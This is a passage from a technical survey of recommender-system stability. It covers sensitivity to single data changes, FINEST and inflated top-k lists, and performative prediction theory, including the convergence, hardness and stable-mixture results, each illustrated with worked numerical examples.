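Oh and colleagues compared the fifth of users for whom the model predicted best with the fifth for whom it predicted worst. The second group already received poorer recommendations, and altering one interaction also changed their top-ten lists more, whichever method selected the interaction.

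### How one change spreads through a model

Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each small batch of data, starting from the values the previous batch left. Changing one interaction therefore changes the adjustment for its batch and the starting values for every later batch. Training passes through the whole dataset many times, so the difference has many chances to grow. All users share these parameters, so a change in one person's history can change everyone else's list.

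The second reason Oh and colleagues give is that training rewards the model only for ranking the user's actual next item as high as possible. If that item is song X, the training score is the same whether song Y comes fourth and song Z fifth or the other way round. Many orders therefore fit the data equally well, and a small change to the model's numbers can replace one with another. This also explains why the lists change but accuracy hardly does.

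Altering the interaction caused the difference in these tests, but the content of the interaction may not matter much. Any small disturbance early in training, such as a different random start, could spread in the same way. If so, the lists are sensitive to the training process in general, and cleaner data would not fix the problem.

### FINEST, a penalty for changing the order

Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2024), in *FINEST*, proposed a remedy that gives the model a reason to keep the rest of the list in order. It takes a model that has already finished training and adjusts it further, which makes it usable on systems already in service:

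1. The existing model ranks the items for every training example. These rankings become the reference lists.
2. The procedure picks 1% of the training interactions at random. It deletes each one, replaces its item or inserts a new interaction before it, with equal probability. Any new item is the least popular one in the data.
3. The model trains on the altered data, with the usual reward for predicting the next item.
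4. For each example that was not altered, the procedure adds a penalty if the model's new scores depart from the order of the reference list.
5. The procedure repeats steps 2 to 4 for 50 rounds, with a new random 1% each time.

The model never learns which interactions will change in the final test, so it has to become less sensitive to changes in general. If s(k) is the new score of the item in place k on the reference list, the penalty for one example is

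Σ max[s(k+1) − s(k) + 0.1, 0] + Σ max[s(k+K) − s(k) + 0.1, 0].

The first sum covers neighbouring pairs among the top K items and keeps them in order. The second compares each of the top K items with the item K places below it, which keeps the next K items from moving up. K was 100 in the main experiments.

The number 0.1 is a safety margin. If two neighbouring items have scores of 2.00 and 1.95, they are in the right order but too close together, so the penalty is 1.95 − 2.00 + 0.1 = 0.05. If their scores swap, the penalty rises to 0.15. The penalty is zero once the first item leads by at least 0.1.

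To test the method, the researchers altered 0.1% of the training interactions, about a thousand in the Last.fm data, so these results are not comparable with those for a single interaction. The table shows the effect of random deletions on Last.fm. Accuracy is measured without deletions and is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the user's actual next item in the list.

| Model | Top-ten Jaccard similarity before | After FINEST | Accuracy before | After FINEST |
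|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiSASRec | 0.275 | 0.659 | 0.154 | 0.164 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.316 | 0.482 | 0.158 | 0.168 |
| LSTM | 0.269 | 0.590 | 0.156 | 0.169 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.275 corresponds to about four shared items in two top-ten lists, and 0.659 to about eight. FINEST also beat five other ways of adjusting a trained model, the best of which raised TiSASRec's similarity only to 0.302. FINEST increased BERT4Rec's rank-biased overlap from 0.763 to 0.853 on data from 2.6 million users of the games platform Steam. The computation took under ten hours.

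The improvement was smaller when CASPER selected the deletions. For LSTM on the Foursquare data, the similarity rose from 0.114 to 0.217, or from about two shared items to between three and four.

Oh and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, using BERT4Rec on the Last.fm data with deletions chosen by CASPER. The similarity was 0.316 for the original model, 0.366 with only simulated changes, 0.435 with only the penalty, and 0.476 with both. The penalty therefore accounted for most of the increase in similarity. Most of the gain in accuracy, however, remained without the penalty, so it probably came from further training on varied data.

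A strong penalty can make the model worse at predicting the next item. It also keeps the model's rankings close to its reference lists, whether or not those lists are good. If an item is at the top of a reference list because earlier users clicked on it when it was shown in a high position, FINEST helps to keep it there. The penalty could also slow the model's response to a real change in users' tastes.

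### Lists that allow for near ties

FINEST improves stability in experiments but does not guarantee it. In *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025) proved a stability guarantee by changing what the ranking method is allowed to return. They point out that stable scores can still produce an unstable list, because a tiny change can reverse two items with almost the same score, and improving the scores cannot prevent this.

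The inflated top-k method returns the k items with the highest scores, plus any others too close to the cut-off to exclude. Whoever applies the method chooses a tolerance ε for how far the scores might move. When only two items compete for the last place, the method returns both if their scores differ by less than ε/√2.

Suppose a film site wants its three best films and sets ε to 0.01, so it treats gaps of up to about 0.007 as ties.

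| Film | Score | Score after the site deletes one user |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.600 | 4.600 |
| B | 4.500 | 4.500 |
| C | 4.312 | 4.309 |
| D | 4.308 | 4.311 |
| E | 4.100 | 4.100 |

An ordinary top three contains A, B and C before the deletion, and A, B and D after it. The inflated method returns A, B, C and D both times, because the gap between C and D is 0.004 before the deletion and 0.002 after it. If C had led D by 0.012, the method would have returned only three films.

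The guarantee depends on how far, in Euclidean distance, the scores move when one data point is deleted. If this distance is below ε for all but a fraction δ of the data points, then the sets returned before and after a deletion have at least k items in common for all but a fraction δ of deletions. This holds for any data and any number of items. For example, if the scores are vote shares among n voters, ε can be √2/n with δ equal to zero. Bagging can provide the necessary stability for algorithms with bounded scores.

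Returning every item would also be stable, but useless. Liang and colleagues therefore proved that their method adds extra items as rarely as possible among rules that give the same protection, always include the ordinary top k and ignore the items' names. Whenever any such rule can return exactly k items, theirs can too.

One test used 100 random samples of 1,000 Netflix users. In each sample, it scored 17,770 films by their average rating, with a small correction for films with few ratings, and then deleted each user in turn. The ordinary top 20 lost at least one film in 12% of deletions on average, and in 85% in the worst sample. The inflated method produced lists averaging 21.2 films. Its lists before and after a deletion shared fewer than 20 films in only 0.9% of deletions on average, and in 3.8% in the worst sample.

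These figures are better evidence for the method than for the theorem. The researchers set ε to 0.01, but if a film has 50 ratings, removing one that is a star above its average moves its score by 0.02. Most deletions therefore probably moved the scores too far for the theorem's guarantee to apply, but the method still worked.

Even the ordinary list was fairly stable in this test, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.988. When a user leaves, average ratings change only for the films they rated, whereas retraining a neural network can change every item's score for every user. The inflated method could be added to such a network, but only if the network's scores were stable enough.

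A site with space for 20 films also has to decide which to leave out when films at the cutoff are nearly tied. If it always leaves out the same one, that film loses exposure because of a difference too small to trust. Alternating the tied films would share the exposure between them.

### Changes to attributes and weights

Researchers also study the stability of rankings that come from a formula, such as league tables of universities. They consider changes to the items' attributes or to the formula's weights, and no users are involved. *Local Stability of Rankings* (Campbell and Moskovitch, 2026) gives an invented example in which the top computer science department would fall to third place if it had four fewer publications on computer systems. It would fall to fourth only if it had 17 fewer, because the top three departments are close together and well ahead of the rest.

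*On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2018) instead varied the weights and defined a ranking's stability as the share of all possible weights that produce it. *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) refined this measure by giving partial credit for weights that produce a similar ranking.

In a recommender that learns from interactions, one click can alter the model's internal weights, and therefore every user's scores, without anyone deciding that it should. In a league table of departments, a change to one department's publications doesn't affect any other department's score. A new set of weights can change all the scores, but an analyst chooses those weights openly.

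### Users' responses to the new list

The tests on recommenders alter the data once, retrain the model and stop before anyone has clicked on the new list. They measure how much a model changes when its data change. The theory of retraining also depends on the sensitivity of the distribution map, which is how much the data change when the model changes.

Users' responses to a popularity ranking can magnify the effect of a single click. Suppose songs A and B are equally good and have 500 clicks each, the site breaks ties alphabetically, and the upper song gets 60% of the clicks. A starts on top, and after another thousand clicks it leads by 1,100 to 900 on average. If the site had deleted one of A's clicks at the start, B would have been on top and would now lead by 1,100 to 899 on average, so A would trail by 201 clicks instead of leading by 200.

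If visitors liked A twice as much as B, however, the same deletion would have little lasting effect. A would get about 57% of the clicks even from second place, and would return to the top after about a hundred more visitors. A test that stops after one retraining would show the same swap in both cases.

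## Retraining as a search for a fixed point, 2020 to 2026

Deleting one click and retraining once shows how much a model responds to its data. A working recommender retrains many times, and each new model changes the data for the next. In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues published a general theory of this process, *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The theory concerns whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model, which here means one that further retraining leaves unchanged.

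*Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a 2023 overview, traces the problem of forecasts that change what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that people's reactions to a published economic forecast make it wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. For example, a site might publish the share of visitors it expects to click on a video, and the actual share might depend on the published one. On a graph of the actual share against the published share, with both axes running from 0 to 1, the forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet it at least once. Sorted lists produce gaps in the curve, which can let it jump over the diagonal, so there may be no correct forecast.

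### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by a list of numbers θ, such as the user and item numbers in matrix factorisation. Standard theory assumes that the data come from the same distribution whichever model is in use. They replace that distribution with a distribution map D(θ), a function that gives the distribution of the data once users respond to model θ. In the earlier example of two equally good songs, the map has two entries. With A on top, 100 visitors produce 60 clicks on A and 40 on B, and with B on top the counts are reversed.

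One round of retraining is then

θ(t+1) = the θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over data z from D(θ(t)),

where t counts the rounds, z is a single data point and ℓ is the loss, a measure of prediction error such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

The map assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. The basic theory also assumes that the operator sees the whole distribution instead of a sample. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining on samples still gets close to a stable model and stays there, but only if users respond at most half as strongly as the basic theory allows. The number of data points their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each data point.

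### Stable models and optimal models

A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on data from D(θ), the distribution of data that θ causes. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss when each model is measured on the data it causes.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same formulas can describe a site where half the videos are comedies and half are lectures. The model predicts a click with probability ½ + θ for a comedy and ½ − θ for a lecture. The site promotes videos it expects people to click on, so the true probabilities are ½ + 0.2 + 0.2θ for a comedy and ½ − 0.2 − 0.2θ for a lecture.

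| Model | θ | Predicted clicks on comedies | Actual clicks on comedies | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The stable model predicts the click rate correctly. The optimal model overestimates it, but this makes users' choices more one-sided and therefore easier to predict, so its prediction error is still lower. The optimal model is not stable, because retraining it on its own data would lower the prediction for comedies to 77%, and later rounds would bring it down to 75%. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error and does not mean that users are better off.

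An operator can check whether a model is stable by collecting new data, refitting and comparing the results. They can't check whether it is optimal this way, because the data don't show how users would respond to a model they have not deployed. The 2023 overview compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

### Why weak feedback settles

The main theorem depends on three quantities:

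- **Sensitivity, L,** limits how far the data can move when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most L times the distance between θ and θ′. The theory measures the distance between datasets by how far, on average, one would have to move the data points to turn one set into the other.
- **Smoothness, β,** limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point changes. A smaller β means a smoother loss.
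- **Curvature, γ,** measures how sharply the loss bends upwards around its lowest point. A loss with high curvature is like a deep bowl, and one with low curvature is like a shallow dish.

The three constants combine to give ρ (rho) = L × β / γ. If two models are a distance of 1 apart, their data differ by at most L, which changes the slope of the loss by at most L × β. The retrained model lies at the minimum of the loss, which therefore moves by at most L × β / γ, so after one round of retraining the two models are at most ρ apart.

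If ρ is below 1, the distance to the stable model after t rounds is at most ρ^t times the starting distance. With ρ at 0.5, ten rounds remove over 99.9% of the distance. Removing 99% takes up to 44 rounds if ρ is 0.9, and up to 459 if it is 0.99. Each round brings any two starting models closer together, so there can be only one stable model. With enough data, the result is therefore also stable across runs.

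Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives an example from video recommendation. A platform promotes videos with a high predicted watch time, so the actual watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction. If the model minimises squared error, then for each video

new prediction = q + b × current prediction,

where q is the number of minutes due to quality and b is the strength of the feedback. In this case ρ is the size of b, ignoring its sign. A negative b could describe a video that bores the wider audience it reaches through promotion. For a video with q = 3 and a first prediction of zero, the predictions develop as follows:

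| b | Next three predictions (minutes) | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 4.5, 5.25 | Settles at 6 |
| −0.5 | 3, 1.5, 2.25 | Settles at 2 |
| 1.2 | 3, 6.6, 10.9 | Grows without limit |

The stable prediction is q / (1 − b). If b is the same positive number below 1 for every video, sorting by this prediction puts the videos in order of quality. Hardt also allows b to differ between videos, which can make the order wrong. A video with q = 3 and b = 0.5 settles at 6 minutes, while a better one with q = 4 and b = 0.2 settles at 5. Retraining puts the worse video first in every run, although ρ is only 0.5.

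Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail if even one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. For example, if the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, its lowest point is always at one end of the allowed range. Retraining can then jump between the two ends forever, no matter how weakly users respond, even though a stable model lies in the middle.

They also proved that every stable model is within a distance of 2 × L × K / γ of every optimal one, where K limits how much the loss can change when a data point changes. So if users barely respond to the model, a stable model is close to the one with the lowest prediction error.

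### Orders that confirm themselves

A ranking can keep a worse item on top if the top position brings it enough clicks. Suppose a podcast app ranks two shows, Harbour and Meadow, by predicted share of clicks, and retrains every week on that week's clicks. If both shows had equal exposure, Meadow would get 54 of every 100 clicks.

| Order in use | Clicks on Harbour | Clicks on Meadow | Order after retraining |
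|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour first | 58 | 42 | Harbour first |
| Meadow first | 34 | 66 | Meadow first |

Both orders are stable, but only the one with Meadow first is optimal, with an average squared error of 0.224 against 0.244. If the app starts with Harbour first, its forecast of 58% still comes true every week, so the operator has no reason to suspect a problem.

Longer lists can have many self-confirming orders. Analytis and colleagues proved that, under a popularity ranking, an order can last only if each item gains clicks faster than the one below it while that order is in use. In one of their examples, an item's chance of the next click is proportional to its appeal plus a bonus for its position. If the bonus falls by one point with each step down the list, an order can last as long as no item is directly above another whose appeal is at least one point greater. With three items whose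 appeals are 5, 4.5 and 3, two of the six possible orders can last. With ten items whose appeals all differ by less than a point, all 3,628,800 orders can last.

The starting order can matter a great deal. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018) models people who search one after another while their clicks update the ranking. If users favour high positions strongly enough, a website's initial advantage over another with the same content grows with each search, and traffic concentrates on the sites that started at the top.

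### Orders that flip

A ranking can also flip at every retraining, as in the earlier restaurant guide whose readers avoided the first entry. Suppose a homepage features two equally funny sketches, and visitors tire of whichever one is on top, so it gets only 45 of every 100 clicks during the week. Each retraining then moves the other sketch to the top, so neither order is stable.

Counting all clicks since the start would not solve the problem. Neither order meets Analytis and colleagues' condition, because the sketch on top always gains clicks more slowly than the one below. Any lead eventually disappears, and the order keeps changing.

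Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme version with a single prediction between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½, and 1 if it is lower. If a model predicts 1, the outcome is 0, so retraining changes the prediction to 0, and the outcome becomes 1. The predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The best possible prediction is ½, even though it is always wrong by ½.

### The jump in a sorted list

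In the podcast app, a rise in Meadow's predicted share from 49.9% to 50.1% swaps the two shows, and Meadow's actual share jumps from 42% to 66%. A change of 0.002 in the prediction moves the data by 0.24, so the sensitivity L must be at least 120. An even smaller change can cause the same jump, so no finite L is large enough. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a strict ranking if position affects clicks, as it did in the experiments with shuffled lists.

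Retraining can still work despite the jump. The podcast app settles after one round because the jump goes in the same direction as the change in the prediction, so there can be a correct forecast on each side of the gap. With the sketches, the jump goes the other way and skips the diagonal, where the forecast would match the outcome, so no forecast is correct.

Such jumps also occur outside rankings when people act on whether a prediction crosses a cut-off. Schools, for example, often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where pupils below such a cut-off were much more likely to graduate than those above it.

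A site can remove the jump by sharing the top position gradually. Suppose the podcast app shows Meadow first to a random share of visitors equal to Meadow's predicted share of clicks, s. Its actual share is then

0.42 + 0.24 × s.

Now ρ is 0.24, and retraining settles at s = 0.42 / 0.76, or about 55%, from any starting point. The worse show can no longer lock in, but about 45% of visitors still see it first. The same rule stops the sketches from flipping. The first sketch's share becomes 0.55 − 0.10 × s, which settles at 50%, so each sketch is on top for half the visitors.

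However, the change must be gradual enough. If the app always shows Harbour first when s is below 45%, always shows Meadow first when s is above 55%, and shifts steadily from one to the other in between, the data no longer change abruptly, but ρ is 2.4 and both 42% and 66% are still stable.

*Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions* (2024) examines how general rules for turning predictions into probabilities of different rankings respond to small changes in the predictions. These rules randomise the order within one model, whereas a stable mixture randomises among several models.

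### Populations that remember earlier models

The distribution map depends only on the currently deployed recommender, but users' clicks also depend on their past. The news reader in the model by Rossi and colleagues could end up with an opinion of 0.50 or −0.10 under the same recommender, and the same list of articles would attract different clicks in the two cases.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the data also depend on the population's current state:

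new data = Tr(current data; model).

The function Tr is called the transition map. Retraining now has to settle on a stable pair of a population that the model no longer changes and a model that best fits that population.

Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable pair if

L × (1 + β / γ) < 1.

Here L limits the effect of both the current data and the model on the next data. The condition is stricter than L × β / γ < 1 because feedback now has two routes. One of their examples can describe interest in a film genre, on an arbitrary scale:

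next interest = 1 + L × current interest + L × predicted interest.

The model has just learned the current interest, so its prediction equals that interest and the two effects add up to 2L. If L is 0.4 and interest starts at 1, interest rises to 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95, and eventually settles at 5. If L is 0.6, interest rises to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and never stops growing. For squared error, β equals γ, so the original condition would have counted both cases as safe, which is wrong for the second.

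The new condition can also be too strict for recommenders. Under the theorem's definitions, β is never smaller than γ, so the condition always requires L to be below ½. L exceeds this limit when tastes mostly carry over from one month to the next, even if recommendations hardly affect them. For example, if next month's interest is 1 + 0.9 × current interest + 0.05 × predicted interest, L is 0.9, but retraining still settles because the two effects add up to 0.95, which is less than 1.

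Some users also respond later than others. Brown and colleagues divided the population into k groups, where the first responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. In a recommender, these could be people who open an app every day and people who open it once a month. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this case under the original condition, ρ < 1.

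They also tested delayed retraining, which keeps each model in place for k rounds until every group has caught up. In simulations of loan applicants in three groups, it reached a stable result with fewer retrainings than the usual method when the response was weak or moderate, but it always took more rounds in total.

Brown and colleagues point out that an operator has no clear way to check whether a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. They present their guarantees as conditional statements that ordinary retraining is sensible if people do not respond too strongly to the model or to their own history.

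### Finding a stable model when feedback is strong

A stable model can exist even if retraining never reaches it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that at least one exists for any finite sensitivity L, provided the loss is convex and continuous and the model's parameters stay within fixed limits. When ρ is above 1, retraining may circle around a stable model or move away from it, but a different method might still find it.

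*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proved that finding a stable model, even approximately, is PPAD-complete once ρ passes 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general way to find one. The PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, is also PPAD-complete, so an efficient method for either problem would also solve the other.

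The proof shows that a search for a stable model can contain any other search for a fixed point. Let T be a continuous function that turns one list of numbers x into another. Anagnostides and colleagues construct users whose responses make retraining turn model x into

(1 − λ) × x + λ × T(x).

Retraining leaves x unchanged only if T(x) = x, so a stable model is a fixed point of T. A general method for finding stable models would therefore also find fixed points of every such function. If λ is small, each retraining changes the model only slightly and ρ is barely above 1. Finding a stable model remains hard even if the loss is squared error and the data depend on the model through a simple linear formula.

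How far ρ must be above 1 for the problem to be hard depends on the accuracy required. For an error tolerance of 0.001, there are hard cases with ρ no higher than about 1.07. If ρ exceeds 1 by much less than the tolerance, efficient methods exist. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, September 2026) showed that the case of ρ = 1 is also solvable, using a method that works from finite samples.

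Anagnostides and colleagues proved a further limit for methods that learn only by deploying a model, retraining and observing the result. In the worst case, the number of retrainings needed to find a stable model grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Faster computers would not reduce this number, because each retraining provides too little information about where a stable model lies. The limit is relevant to operators because they usually learn how users respond only by deploying models.

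These results rule out a method that quickly finds a single stable model for every system with strong feedback, unless all PPAD problems are easy. They do not show that any particular recommender is a hard case. The podcast app has only two orders to try, and popularity rankings of any length settle without a special method if a higher rank brings an item more clicks. Real users may also respond in more regular ways than the users in the proof. Anagnostides and colleagues left open the usual form of strategic classification, where people change their details to get a better decision, and they suspect that its structure makes it easier.

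Neither the hardness result nor the convergence theorem applies to strict rankings, because both assume a finite ρ. A stable order may be easy to find, as with the podcasts, or may not exist, as with the sketches.

Farina and Perdomo call the assumption of weak influence (ρ below 1) "patently false in practice", and Hardt also treats strong influence as normal, so the difficulty probably arises often. An operator can lower ρ by adding a penalty that increases the curvature of the loss. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this changes the problem, and that a strong enough penalty can remove the stable models the operator wanted to find.

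## Stable mixtures of models and regularised retraining

When visitors tire of whichever sketch is on top, no order is stable under retraining. When feedback is strong, a stable model can exist but be very hard to find. Researchers published two ways around these problems in 2026. The first keeps several models and picks among them at random, so that the collection is stable even if none of its members is. The second adds a training penalty that dampens the feedback enough for retraining to settle.

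### Regret and stable mixtures

A mixture is a set of models with a probability for each. When a user arrives, the system draws one model and shows that model's list. Epsilon-greedy recommendation also relies on chance, but it swaps in single items, while a mixture switches between whole models. Users respond to the list they see, so the mixture's data are a blend of the data that its members cause. A mixture is stable to within ε if its average loss on this blend is at most ε higher than that of the best single model on the same data. (Here ε is a margin of error, not a share of random recommendations.)

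In February 2026, in a paper they revised in November, Farina and Perdomo proved that an operator can reach a stable mixture however users respond. The proof uses regret, a standard measure for algorithms that pick a model, see a data point, and then pick the next model. After T rounds,

regret = Σ ℓ(z(t); θ(t)) − the lowest possible value of Σ ℓ(z(t); θ),

where θ(t) is the model in round t, z(t) is the data point that follows, and θ is a single model kept throughout. Suppose an algorithm predicts 0, 1, 0, 1 and the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0. Its squared errors add up to 4. A constant prediction of ½ would have had a total of 1, so the regret is 3.

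A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round falls to zero for every possible sequence of data. Those sequences must include ones where each data point depends on the model just chosen, because users click after they see the recommendations.

An operator can run any deterministic no-regret algorithm for T rounds, keep all T models and draw each with equal probability. The theorem guarantees that this mixture is stable to within regret/T, on average over the randomness in the data. It holds for any distribution map, including those with the sudden jumps that occur when two items in a sorted list swap places.

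The proof compares the algorithm's models with an arbitrary competitor θ′:

1. On the data points that users actually produced, the algorithm's total loss exceeds the competitor's by at most the regret. This follows directly from the definition.
2. The operator fixes each model before users respond, so each data point is a fair draw from the distribution that the model causes. The difference in loss on that one point may be higher or lower than the difference on the whole distribution, but the two are equal on average.
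3. The mixture's average loss on the whole distributions therefore exceeds the competitor's by at most regret/T. Since θ′ could be any model, no single model does better than this.

Random variation does not cancel out exactly in any one run. A second version of the theorem gives a guarantee for a single run that holds with high probability, with an added error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

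Ordinary retraining needs only two changes to qualify. The operator must refit on all the data so far instead of only the latest, and must then draw among the past models instead of keeping the last one. If the loss has curvature of at least γ and its slope never exceeds G, the resulting mixture is stable to within

G² / (2γ) × (log T + 1) / T.

Unlike the earlier guarantee for retraining on samples, this bound does not require exponentially many data points. Gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each data point, also works. It works without curvature too, but the error then shrinks only as 1/√T.

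### A prediction that defeats itself

Farina and Perdomo illustrate the theorem with a version of the earlier example in which retraining on the latest data makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. In their version, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most ½, and 0 otherwise.

Mixing those two models in equal parts does not help. Each model is always wrong by 1, so the average squared error is 1. A constant prediction of ½ would have had an error of ¼ on the mixture's data, which are half zeros and half ones. The mixture is therefore 0.75 away from stability.

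Retraining on all the data so far means predicting the average of past outcomes. If the first prediction is ½, the process continues as follows:

| Round | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 6 | 3/5 | 0 |

The prediction returns to ½ in every odd round and approaches ½ from above over the even rounds. The outcomes still alternate, but the predictions are now close to the best constant. The mixture of all past models is 0.119 away from stability after 10 rounds, 0.018 after 100 and 0.002 after 1,000. The general bound for 100 rounds is 0.056, so the mixture is closer to stability than the theorem guarantees.

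The models in this mixture become almost identical, but the mixture still needs more than one. If a single model always predicted ½, the outcome would always be 1, so retraining would move its prediction to 1. The mixture works because about half of its models lie exactly at the cut-off and the rest just above it, which keeps the outcomes evenly split.

The same happens with the two sketches. If the site refits on all clicks so far, its predicted share for each sketch stays close to 50% and keeps crossing the cut-off. A mixture of these models puts each sketch on top about half the time, and no single model would have predicted the clicks better.

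### Users with memories and rival platforms

The proof does not depend on how users respond to recommendations, so Farina and Perdomo could extend it to users who remember earlier ones. On a music platform, for example, today's listening depends on months of past playlists. The guarantee then applies to the sequence of models in the order they were deployed. Their average loss is at most regret/T higher than that of the best fixed model on the same data.

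This is weaker than the guarantee for a mixture. An operator who later draws at random from the old models will serve listeners with a different history, and may get different data. The comparison also takes the listeners' tastes as given. If the playlists have turned a jazz fan into a pop fan, the sequence can still be stable, because the theorem does not account for what the listener would have liked after other playlists.

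The result also covers several platforms that compete for the same users. Narang and colleagues (2023) required the squares of the platforms' ρ values to add up to less than 1, where ρ measures the strength of feedback. Four platforms with a ρ of 0.5 each do not meet this condition. Farina and Perdomo require only that each platform run its own no-regret algorithm, regardless of the number of platforms.

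### Stability with fewer deployments

Each round of a no-regret algorithm deploys a new model. In September 2026, Farina and Perdomo argued that deployment is often the main bottleneck. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At 36 deployments a year, the 1,000 rounds in the example above would take about 28 years.

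Their new algorithm searches the space of possible models by cutting it into pieces:

1. It starts with a region that contains all the allowed models.
2. It picks a model near the middle of the region, deploys it and collects a batch of data.
3. It calculates the direction in which a change to the model would increase the loss on those data. It then discards the part of the region that lies in that direction.
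4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the remaining region is very small.
5. It calculates a probability for each deployed model so that the mixture is stable. This step uses only the recorded data.

The loss must be convex, meaning it never curves downwards, so that no model in a discarded part can beat the deployed model on the data that the deployed model caused. Once almost nothing is left, every competitor has at least one deployed model that it beats by only a small margin, if at all. The minimax theorem from game theory then guarantees that there is a weighting of the deployed models that no competitor beats by more than that margin.

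With a single parameter, the method repeatedly halves an interval. In the self-defeating example, it would deploy ½, ¾, ⅝, 9/16 and so on, reaching about 0.501 at the tenth deployment. A mixture that draws ½ and 0.501 with equal probability is within 0.0005 of stability. Retraining on all data was still 0.002 away after 1,000 deployments.

In general, the algorithm needs about d × log(1/ε) deployments for a model with d parameters, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The number of data points needed per deployment grows in proportion to about 1/ε², or 1/ε if the loss has curvature. The algorithm therefore suits a platform with many users and few chances to change its model.

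Farina and Perdomo also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case once ε is below about 1/d. They constructed users whose responses to a model reveal only the height and slope of a hidden bowl-shaped function at one point. Averaging the models in any stable mixture locates the bottom of the bowl. Earlier research had shown that finding the bottom takes about d × log(1/ε) measurements, and here each measurement is a deployment.

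Even this minimum is impractical for a large recommender. Matrix factorisation with five numbers for each of 4,000 users and 200 items has 21,000 parameters. With ε at 0.001, the formula gives about 145,000 deployments, or 4,000 years at 36 a year. The bounds for retraining on all data and for gradient descent do not contain d directly, so these methods may need fewer deployments when the model is large and a rough result is enough. The new algorithm is most useful for small models, such as a formula that combines a few dozen signals into one score.

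The guarantees also require a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo give an example with a non-convex loss in which every mixture is at least ¼ away from stability. Matrix factorisation multiplies the users' numbers by the items' numbers, so its loss is not convex when training adjusts both. The losses of neural networks are not convex either. The guarantees could cover a system that keeps the items' numbers fixed and refits only the users' numbers.

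### When one model is enough

A mixture is awkward to run because the operator must keep many old models in service and the same user may see a different list on each visit. Farina and Perdomo proved that the operator can sometimes replace it with one model whose parameters are the average of those in the mixture. If the loss has curvature and ρ is at most 1, the averaged model is stable to within the same ε, provided the mixture meets a slightly stricter definition of stability. Their algorithm's mixtures meet this definition when each batch of data is large enough.

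The number of deployments does not grow as ρ approaches 1, where ordinary retraining slows down badly.

Averaging fails in the self-defeating example, where ρ has no finite value. The average of ½ and 0.501 is just above ½, so the outcome is always 0 and retraining would move the model to 0. Sorted lists also change abruptly when two scores cross, so an operator who wants a stable mixture of two orders generally has to keep showing both.

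### Stable mixtures that rank badly

A stable mixture can still put the wrong item first. If the podcast app from the earlier example starts by ranking the worse show, Harbour, first and retrains on all clicks so far, its prediction for Harbour stays near 58% and Harbour stays on top. The regret is close to zero, so the mixture of past models is stable, but nearly all of those models rank Harbour first.

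If the app had started with Meadow first, it would have reached a different stable mixture with the better show on top. Any blend of the two would also be stable, because each model already predicts the clicks it causes as well as possible. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a good order or the same order in every run. Farina and Perdomo cite worst cases in which the stable model has the highest loss of any model when each is evaluated on the data it causes. They leave open which conditions would make stable models optimal too.

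A mixture can also be perfectly stable while never showing the best item in the catalogue, because the loss counts only the data that the mixture causes. If the system never shows an excellent song, its low prediction for that song adds nothing to the loss, and no competitor can lower the loss by predicting the song's appeal correctly. Showing items at random would reveal the error, but neither theorem requires this.

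Even for items with plenty of data, a low prediction error does not guarantee the right ranking. Suppose users would click on song A with probability 50% and song B with probability 48%. A model that predicts 48.5% for A and 49% for B has a far smaller squared error than one that predicts 60% and 40%, but only the second ranks A first. The mistake does listeners little harm because the songs are almost equally good. It harms A's musicians more if the top place brings most of the clicks.

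### A penalty that makes retraining settle

Hardt keeps a single model and changes how it trains. In the earlier watch-time example, where each new prediction is q (quality) plus b (feedback strength) times the current one, the predictions grow without limit if b is 1.2. Hardt adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the squared error, which turns the rule into

new prediction = (q + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ).

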